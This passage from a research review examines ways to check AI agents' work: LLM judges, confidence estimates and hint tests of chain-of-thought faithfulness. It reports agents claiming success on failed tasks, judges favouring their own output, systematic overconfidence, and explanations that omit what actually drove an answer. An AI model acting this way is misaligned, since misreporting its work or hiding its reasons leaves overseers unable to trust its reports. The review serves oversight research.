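The paper also compares the classifier with the judges as ways to choose runs for human review. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. However, the paper's precision figures show that these two percentages come from different mixes of runs.

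Of the 10% of runs that the classifier flagged, half were false successes. If those were 72% of all the false successes, then false successes made up about 7% of the runs. Of the 10% that the judge flagged, 58% were false successes, and those were 13% of all the false successes, so false successes must have made up about 45% of the runs. In such a set, even a perfect judge that flagged only 10% of the runs could find no more than 22% of the false successes.

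AUROC does not depend on the proportion of false successes, so it allows a fairer comparison. If the scores for true and false successes follow two bell curves of equal width, and 7% of runs are false successes, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to finding about 72% of the false successes when 10% of runs are flagged. This suggests that the published figure comes from the easier test with shared tasks. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.83 would mean finding about 45%, and the judge's 0.64 about 20%. The classifier would still find more than twice as many as the judge, but its advantage would be much smaller than 72% against 13%.

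The classifier may also have partly learned the labelling rule. Every false success had to contain a confident phrase and no admission of failure, but Advani did not apply this filter to the true successes. The phrases the classifier relied on most included "has been", "successfully" and "I cannot". Advani also trained it on everything except the closing message and still got an AUROC of 0.92. But that test appears to have used tasks shared between the training and test data, so the classifier may have recognised tasks that agents often fail.

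The classifier did not transfer well to new kinds of work. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, barely above the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised a simpler version to 0.83. However, labelling those examples requires finding out which runs really failed. A shop that can do this by querying its refunds table could make the same query after every run instead of using the classifier.

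### What a reference answer adds

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier stage of an agent's work, its plan for which tools to call. They generated 3,808 office tasks, each with 8 to 19 available tools and one reference sequence of two to five calls. They wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request, with the harder versions leaving more unsaid. Five models wrote plans, but nobody carried them out, so there was no end state to inspect.

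Six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: choice of tools, parameters, order of calls and coverage of the request. A program scored the same criteria by comparing the plan with the reference sequence. The paper's alignment measure is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's. A judge that gives 0.5 when the program gives 1 gets half credit, so an alignment of 80% does not mean that 80% of verdicts were right.

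Verma and colleagues report that without the reference sequence, all six judges ended up between 77% and 82% on hard requests, whatever their size. They describe this as a ceiling set mainly by the difficulty of the task. But a judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score, and that is already close to the "ceiling":

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks for every plan | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference |
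|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% |

On plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the judges did no better than they would have by giving everything full marks. Their instructions encouraged this by making full marks the default. When the researchers changed the default to half marks, average alignment rose by at most one point for the three strongest planning models but by four to six points for the two weakest. The apparent ceiling therefore depends heavily on the quality of the plans and the wording of the instructions.

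The reference sequence helped every judge on hard requests when one of the two smallest models had written the plan. On plans by Llama 3.3 70B, it helped some judges and hurt others. Across all the tasks, it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Most of Gemini's loss was in scoring the order of the calls.

The paper suggests that these judges marked plans down for using a different but equally good order. In its worked examples, however, the reference made Gemini too lenient. In one example, the request needed three steps, but the plan never called the third tool. Gemini gave the plan's order full marks with the reference and half marks without it.

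The researchers also gave judges a reference from an unrelated task. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the right reference or the unrelated one, and 84.6% with none. Having any reference seems to have changed how Gemini scored, regardless of the contents. However, the paper's main results give Gemini 82.2% for what should be the same test with the right reference, which weakens this evidence.

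The program can also be the one that is wrong. In one task, a customer wants to know whether a $184.73 purchase was unusual for her. The reference checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the two results. An agent checked the amount first, which works equally well. The judge gave it full marks, but the program gave it 0.33 for order because only one of the three calls was in the expected position.

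There may be many such cases. The program scored GPT-5.4's plans below those of Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and weaker model. People who checked 120 hard plans agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, but with only 82.5% of its scores for parameters. When a task has several valid solutions, a reference is most useful if it lists the conditions that any correct answer must meet.

### Errors planted in research reports

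Research agents search for sources and write long reports with citations. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to plant one error at a time in such agents' trajectories and reports. Two annotators then confirmed that the new version contained the intended error and the original did not. Fourteen models acted as judges and scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

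The table shows the highest score that any judge achieved for each group of errors:

| Planted error | Pairs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: shallow reflection on results | 40 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning: repeating the same searches | 29 | 48.3% |
| Reasoning: ignoring or inventing evidence | 71 | 38.0% |
| Tools: choosing the wrong tool | 11 | 90.9% |
| Tools: wrong or missing search terms, irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% |
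| Tools: claims that the sources do not support | 54 | 51.9% |
| Report: incomplete or off-topic | 58 | 43.1% |
| Report: false claims, bad citations or missing support | 83 | 51.8% |
| Report: poor writing | 30 | 50.0% |
| Report: incoherence | 29 | 65.5% |

No judge was best at finding every kind of error. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, had the highest overall score for reasoning errors (45.7%), while GPT-5.3-Codex led on tool errors (54.5%) and report errors (47.5%). The best judges usually noticed when an agent chose the wrong kind of tool, though the test had only 11 examples of this error. They did much worse at checking whether the evidence supported a claim, which is a serious weakness in a judge of research.

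A tie, where the judge gives both versions the same score, counts as a miss, so a judge can score below 50% without doing worse than guessing. Judges rated long documents on short scales, so ties were probably common. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning errors, almost certainly because it tied nearly every time. These results show that whole-document scores are often too coarse to reflect a single error, but not how often a judge would call a seriously flawed report good.

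The errors also varied a lot in importance. One edit replaced "selenate" with "selenite", a different compound, and made a scientific claim false. Another changed "admits" to "admit", and a judge can reasonably give a long report the same mark with or without that grammatical slip. A third swapped two citation numbers, which a judge can't reliably detect without knowing what the two sources contain.

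Judges did much better when they rated one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's score rose from 37% to 56% on reasoning errors and from 38% to 55% on report errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by more. Part of this gain may disappear on real runs, because the researchers gave the judge the altered step or passage. Someone who doesn't know where the error is would need the judge to rate every step, and it would raise some false alarms. A few problems, such as a report drifting off its topic, were easier to see in the whole document.

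Wang and colleagues also asked judges to pick the original from a set that included four to seven damaged versions. Accuracy fell further, especially for trajectories. This matters for anyone who uses a judge to choose the best of several attempts by an agent.

### Whether judges favour their own model's work

Companies often use the same model as both agent and judge, and some evidence suggests that models favour their own work. Zheng and colleagues reported this bias in 2023. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text (cited in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, 2026).

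A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which makes bias hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounted for this by subtracting a trusted quality score from the judge's score. Some preference for their own answers remained, even in models trained to reason at length.

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. In that case, it would be just as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared the two kinds of votes and found that only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Those examples accounted for about 90% of the total measured preference, so the correction removed many weak cases but not the main effect.

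A judge's belief about who produced a piece of work can affect its score more than who actually produced it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, which removed any clues from writing style. The judges showed no self-preference when they did not know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the agent's name is therefore an easy precaution, though it may help less with full trajectories, where the judge could recognise the agent's style.

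There is much less evidence from agent tasks. Verma and colleagues used GPT-5.4 both to write plans and to judge them. Compared with the program's scores, it overrated its own plans by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the range of its errors on other models' plans. On the order of calls, however, it overrated its own plans by 0.172 and no other model's by more than 0.008. This could be self-preference, but the program penalises valid alternative orders, so the higher scores GPT-5.4 gave itself may have been fair if it used such orders more often than other models did.

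A judge from another company would avoid any preference for its own work, but it could still miss the same errors. When Verma and colleagues averaged the scores of all six judges, the average was no better than the best single judge.

### Why other studies found better judges

These results look much worse than the roughly 90% agreement with people that Zhuge and colleagues reported for their judge agent. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases, because agreement studies usually include failures that the agent admitted, and those are easy to grade. A judge that believed every clear claim or admission in a closing message would accept only about 3% of the telecom failures in τ²-bench, leaving aside the ambiguous ones. It would accept 45% of the failures in the airline tasks. On Advani's main test, which leaves out honest failures, it would accept every failed run.

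Access to evidence also matters. In AJ-Bench, it raised the same models' scores by about 13 points. Advani's judges could read the results of the agent's tool calls but could not query the database, so their poor scores are weak evidence of how well judge agents perform. Even a judge agent would miss an incorrect refund amount unless it knew how much the customer was owed.

A good reference supplies that kind of information. The professionals' criteria in APEX-Agents did so, and agreement was nearly perfect. A list of expected actions helped Advani's judges much less, perhaps because they still had to decide whether any difference from the list mattered.

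Stronger models would probably do better on Advani's test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five judges, had the highest score under every prompt, and the study included no judge from 2026. But a stronger model probably won't be enough by itself. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half or more of the planted errors in each of the three areas when they scored whole trajectories and reports. A newer model can also make a judge stricter about good work, as it did when Rosset and colleagues upgraded two older judges.

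A judge agent that checks the evidence itself can still be swayed by a false claim. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had correctly reorganised a set of files, but the researchers told the judge that an expert had verified the opposite. The judge inspected the folders and confirmed that all 21 files had moved, just as it had without the false information. It then chose an interpretation of the requirement that it called "debatable", marked the requirement unmet and gave the run 45%. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to have the judge record its findings before it sees the agent's closing message or anyone else's verdict.

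## Experiments on agents' confidence that they succeeded

A company can ask for the probability that a run succeeded instead of asking a judge to pass or fail it. An agent that just declares a task finished is also giving a kind of confidence score, but one with only two possible values.

### How to get a confidence score

The method that needs the least compute is to ask a model for its confidence as a number between 0 and 100. This takes at most one extra model call and works with any model, including commercial ones that return only text.

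Another method uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens in the agent's final message all had high probabilities, the confidence score is high. This needs no extra model calls, but the developers of many leading models don't release the probabilities, so researchers sometimes run the agent's text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) points out that this workaround requires the exact text the agent had in view at each step, which may be impossible to recover from an agent hosted in the cloud. Another problem is that token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, so an agent that always ends with "Your refund is on its way" will get a high score whether or not it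 issued a refund.

Researchers can also run the agent several times and count how often the results agree. If eight of ten runs send $80 to the customer's card, that result gets a score of 80%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and each needs its own copy of the shop's systems, or the customer might get ten refunds. The score is also misleading if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

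Finally, researchers can train a separate predictor on trajectories whose results they already know. The predictor costs little to run, but someone has to label the trajectories first, and the labels can go out of date when the company changes the agent or its tools.

### From single questions to long runs

These methods were developed for single questions. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly, and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues published strategies for getting calibrated scores by asking models for them, and Kuhn and colleagues published a method that accounts for differently worded answers having the same meaning. Later studies compared models with people. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut,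 2025) reported that models' predictions of their own success on trivia questions were about as accurate as people's or better.

A long run is harder to score because it gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent takes 30 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result, it will succeed only about 55% of the time. Someone who looked only at its confidence in the last step would expect 98%. Multiplying the probabilities for each step can also be too pessimistic, because agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes. Some failures come from the tools, so the model's confidence in its own choices doesn't cover them.

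*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes scoring a whole run by the last, the average or the lowest of the agent's confidence values for each step. Suppose the shop's agent is 40% confident when it picks the customer's account and 95% confident in each of its four other steps, including the last. The last value is 95%, the average is 84% and the lowest is 40%. If the agent picked the wrong account, the lowest value gives the best warning. But if it confirmed the account number in the next step, 40% is far too low for the run.

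### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a single probability that the whole task would succeed. They drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and new instances of the same models then estimated the chance of success. The method falls somewhere between asking an agent about its own work and using a judge.

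The copies had read-only access, so they could not see the test results. A copy saw only the task and the project's code before the work, the trajectory so far during the work, and the finished patch afterwards. In a variant of the last condition, the researchers told the copy to look for bugs before estimating. The table shows the average estimates and the AUROC, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

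| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

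All three models were badly overconfident at every point in the table. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

Faulty tests may account for some of the gap. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and judged roughly 24% of the tasks to be broken in ways that can fail correct work. If the same share of tasks were broken in this experiment, and the tests had rejected a correct patch on every broken task, the true success rates would be as high as 59% for GPT, 46% for Gemini and 51% for Claude. These rates are still below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the copies predicted after the work. The agents were therefore still overconfident, but for Claude in particular the overconfidence may be much smaller than the published 34 points.

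The evidence on whether the estimates distinguish successes from failures is weaker. Of the seven intervals in the table, only the one for Claude after it looked for bugs lies entirely above 0.5, and only slightly. The results are consistent with most of the estimates being no better than chance, but also with some of them being moderately useful.

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the copy's confidence. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the copy estimated a 45% chance of success, on the grounds that the setting's exact internal name probably couldn't be found without a reference. Once it was shown the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound,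 but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but none of the differences is statistically significant. If the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all favour the earlier estimate one time in eight.

### Doubts during the run

The agents' average confidence fell between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through their runs, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. A company might hope to use such a drop to stop a failing run early.

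This would not have worked for GPT and Claude, because their confidence fell on successful and failed runs alike. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the runs that went on to succeed (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so stopping the runs with the biggest drops would have ended more good runs than bad ones. Gemini's AUROC, by contrast, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point and stayed there.

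Claude's calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 over the same period, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The later estimates were closer to the true success rate on average but less useful for telling which runs would succeed.

### What the bug-finding prompt changed

Telling the copies to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed was meant to make a new identifier appear in search results in Open Library, a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, found that a later function would drop the identifier from the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

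A prompt like this can help by making the model more pessimistic about every patch, which improves calibration when most patches are wrong, or by lowering its confidence mainly in the wrong ones, which helps to identify them. GPT only became more pessimistic overall. Its estimates fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones. Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16. This suggests that those two models found real faults, although differences of that size could be due to chance.

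Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models were overconfident because they favoured their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. Gemini's average confidence was 72% in its own patches and 91% in GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches also passed more often in the main experiment. All four averages were too high, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

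### What rescaling can repair

Overconfidence is easy to correct on average if the true results of some earlier runs are known. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which converts each score with a smooth, rising curve fitted to past scores and results. This cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01 without changing the order of its scores.

A small invented example shows what this is worth. An agent writes 100 patches, of which 35 are correct, and the scores fall into four groups of 25:

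| Stated confidence | Correct patches | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 11 of 25 | 44% |
| 80% | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| 70% | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| 50% | 7 of 25 | 28% |

The stated scores average 73% and have an AUROC of 0.57, much like GPT's. Rescaling reduces the calibration error from 0.38 to zero and leaves the AUROC at 0.57.

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $200, skipping a review saves money only when a patch has more than a 90% chance of being correct. Using the stated scores, the company would release the 25 patches marked 92% without review. Fourteen of them are wrong, so it would lose $2,800 to save $500. The rescaled scores are all well below 90%, so the company would review every patch and be $2,300 better off, but rescaling would not reduce the number of reviews.

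Suppose instead that the company has time for only 25 reviews. It would review the 25 patches with the lowest scores, which are the same patches before and after rescaling, and find 18 failures. If it chose 25 patches at random, it would find about 16. Either way, it would release more than 45 bad patches.

The calibration error of 0.01 is also less impressive than it looks. Kaddour and colleagues mention no separate set of test tasks, so they may have fitted and tested the curve on the same 100 patches. Scores that barely separate good patches from bad ones can reach a near-zero calibration error if the curve moves them all close to 35%. Such a curve would also be wrong for a different mix of tasks. If the agent succeeded on only 20% of a harder set, the rescaled scores would be about 15 points too high.

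### Decisions when failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues studied how overconfidence affects a model's decisions. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, without letting them attempt the task or reason about it first. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily with capability.

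The researchers then offered the models contracts in sequences of nine. For each contract, a model could decline and earn nothing, or accept the task and earn $1 for a correct solution or lose $1 for a wrong one. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable tasks would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

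GPT-4.1 learned little from its losses and kept earning about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they went on. However, these models barely got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random would have left the average profit at zero, so they must already have had some useful information that their optimism had kept them from using.

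Each model's decisions were close to rational given the probabilities it stated. It accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold and declined the rest. This is some evidence that stated confidence is meaningful, since it predicts what the model will do. Suppose a contract earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure. A model that believes it has a 70% chance of success expects to gain 40 cents. If the true chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average, even though accepting made sense given what it believed.

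Real decisions may be harder than these. The researchers built the contracts from tasks that either all or none of the models they first tested could solve. This left out borderline tasks, where a good confidence score would be most useful.

### Confidence in the agent that is doing the work

In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten OpenAI and Claude models work on 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told it in its instructions that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the tasks.

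The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models did better for the first few steps, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but the advantage disappeared when their confidence rose on the other tasks too. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

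In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell instead, perhaps because of how it was measured. Barkan's team questioned the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour's team showed an unfinished run to a fresh copy. A fresh copy may notice everything that is still missing, while a working agent sees its own progress. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different models and tasks. Neither trend was a reliable sign of whether a run would succeed.

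### Confidence after agents talk to each other

Letting several agents discuss a problem can make their confidence less informative. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of open models answer questions in medicine, finance and other subjects and write short programs. Each group usually had three, five or seven agents. The agents answered independently in the first round, and in later rounds they saw one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores.

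During the discussion, confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points in groups that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in groups that ended with a right one. Final confidence averaged 89% for wrong answers and 93% for right ones. If these averages all cover the same discussions, the groups had started at about 79% and 88%, so the discussion shrank the gap from about nine points to four. Part of this may be because agents that start at 88% have less room to become more confident. Even so, the final scores are less useful for telling wrong answers from right ones than the scores before the discussion.

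Early agreement was a better sign that the answer was right. Discussions that ended after one round, usually because the agents had independently given the same answer, reached the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. The questions that settled quickly were probably easier, but a confidence score only has to predict whether the answer is right. This is also some evidence for measuring agreement between repeated attempts. However, these were mostly short questions with answers that are easy to compare, whereas two agents can change a codebase in very different ways and both be right.

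### Scoring the parts of a run separately

King and colleagues developed a method that breaks the claim "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims. For the refund, the smaller claims might be that the agent cancelled the right order, issued exactly one refund of $80, sent it to the original card and got the customer's confirmation first. A model finds evidence for each claim in the trajectory and labels the evidence as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. The last label is useful because agents often stop without confirming that an action worked. A separate model call then estimates the probability of each claim, and the method multiplies these probabilities to get the final score. If the four claims get 98%, 90%, 95% and 92%, the run gets 77%.

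Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the claims are independent given the trajectory and together amount to success. The researchers acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly. The model also cannot open the account or run code, so in this respect it works like a text-only judge that gives a probability.

The test covered 2,094 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from the harder part of SWE-bench Verified, from EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows with many tools) and from SkillsBench (long tasks that draw on specialised skills). The agents succeeded on 73%, 39% and 49% of these tasks, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B, a much smaller open model, rated the runs. Each cell in the table shows the calibration error followed by the AUROC.

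| Method | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| Asking Qwen-3.8 | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Ten true-or-false verdicts by Qwen-3.8 | 0.24 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Token probabilities from Qwen-3.8 | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Separate claims, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.24 / 0.67 | 0.22 / 0.65 |
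| Separate claims, Qwen-3.8 | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

Simply asking a recent frontier model to estimate the chance of success worked badly. On the office workflows, 39% of runs succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error of 0.58 implies that it gave them an average success probability of about 97%. Its AUROC there was 0.5, the same as chance. The smaller model did better on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol was rating other models' runs, so these results don't show how it would rate its own.

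Asking for ten verdicts and counting how many were "true" did not help much. This repeats only the judgment, not the agent's run, so all ten verdicts can contain the same mistake about the same record. When all ten agree, the score is also 100% or 0%, and acting on a wrong score of 100% has serious consequences.

The token probabilities seem well calibrated on SWE-bench Verified, but only because they barely varied and averaged 69%, close to the success rate of 73%. Their AUROC was slightly below chance.

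Scoring the claims separately gave the best calibration with either model. With GPT-5.6 Sol it also found failures better, raising the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 on all three benchmarks. With Qwen-3.8 it greatly improved calibration, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified and hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. Some of the improvement in calibration probably comes from the multiplication itself, since multiplying several probabilities below 100% always gives a lower number and the original estimates were too high. In a test on separate runs, the calibration error was 0.35 when a model built the same claims but gave one overall estimate, and 0.10 when the researchers scored the claims separately and multiplied the scores.

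The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. Giving every run the agent's average success rate, with no information about the individual run, would produce scores of about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25 on the three benchmarks. The best version of the new method did about as well, scoring 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24. That is still an achievement, because the method needs no labelled runs to find the success rate and costs only $0.04 to $0.07 per run, but it is a weak basis for deciding which outputs to review.

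The better calibration carried over to other agents. King and colleagues tried the method with Qwen-3.8 on about 300 SWE-bench Verified runs by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and about 300 by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Compared with simply asking, the method lowered the calibration error from 0.19 to 0.05 for Codex and from 0.19 to 0.11 for Claude Code. But it also lowered the AUROC, from 0.63 to 0.61 for Codex and, for Claude Code, from 0.64 to 0.54, which is close to chance.

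### Learning from past runs

A predictor trained on labelled runs can better separate successes from failures. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates 48 features from the token probabilities in each run. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level at the beginning and end, and the length of the run. A simple statistical model turns the features into a probability of success. The model takes very little computing to train, and in the paper's experiments it worked better than neural networks when only 100 to 400 labelled runs were available.

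On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was 0.71, compared with 0.59. These are clear gains, but the agents were mostly using tools to answer questions, not to change files or databases. A Gemini 2.5 Pro judge labelled the results and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on a sample.

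The most striking calibration result came from HLE, a set of extremely difficult questions, where the error fell from 0.66 to 0.03. However, the predictor was only slightly better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.61. Judging by the published scores, the agent got only about 10% of the questions right, so giving every answer a 10% chance of being correct would produce a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as the predictor's.

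Zhang and colleagues report that their predictors also worked on new kinds of tasks without retraining. On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require planning and tools, a version trained on several datasets had the lowest calibration error of the methods they tried. But the method can't be used with a model whose developer withholds token probabilities, and the tests used older models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

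### Training an agent to state its chances

Another option is to train the agent itself to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three simulated environments: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). At each step the agent chose an action and stated the probability that the whole run would succeed. Its reward for the estimate was

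1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent earns most on average by stating the true probability. For example, if it has a 30% chance of success, claiming 30% earns an average of 0.79, while claiming 90% earns 0.43.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded runs. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. These figures are for individual steps, each counted as a success if its run eventually succeeded, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for whole runs above. Six versions of the reward formula gave similar results in WebShop, while training on the task alone left the AUROC at 0.56.

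Much of this information was also available from how far into the run a step came and how much text the agent had written. A predictor using only those two facts reached AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, higher than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. When both were controlled for, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained model's were close to chance, so the training did add information, especially in WebShop.

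In a further experiment, the agent learned while carrying out tasks in ALFWorld. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall. The AUROC of its early estimates rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward. Some of the improvement carried over to TextWorld. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company could use such estimates to decide which tasks to give the agent, but they would be less useful for choosing which of several finished attempts to accept.

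## Experiments on whether explanations show what drove an answer

An agent's explanation gives a reviewer more to check than a confidence score does. If the agent argues that a refund is right, the reviewer can check the argument against the shop's records. But the reviewer needs an experiment to find out whether the agent's stated reason for acting was the real one.

### How the hint test works

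In the usual experiment, researchers change the input in a way that alters the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions what they changed. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model now answers A. The added sentence probably caused the switch, so an explanation that discusses only chemistry leaves out what decided the answer.

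If the researchers do this with 100 questions, the model might switch to the hinted answer on 30 of them and mention the professor in 12 of those 30 explanations. Its acknowledgement rate is then 12 out of 30, or 40%. The other 70 questions don't count, because the hint did not change the answer.

The same test would work on the refund agent. Researchers could add a note to the customer's file saying that she has a large following online. If the agent then grants a refund it had refused without the note, but explains only that the order qualified under the shop's policy, the explanation is unfaithful.

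Some switches happen by chance, which can make a model look less faithful than it is. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on a set of hard science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If 10 of the 30 switches in the example above happened by chance, and none of the explanations for those 10 mentioned the professor, the true acknowledgement rate would be 12 out of 20, or 60%.

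### The first experiments

Turpin and colleagues tested chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They showed models worked examples with the options reordered so that the right answer was always A. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose A on new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the ordering, even when they gave detailed reasons for a wrong answer.

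Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with none of its reasoning, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

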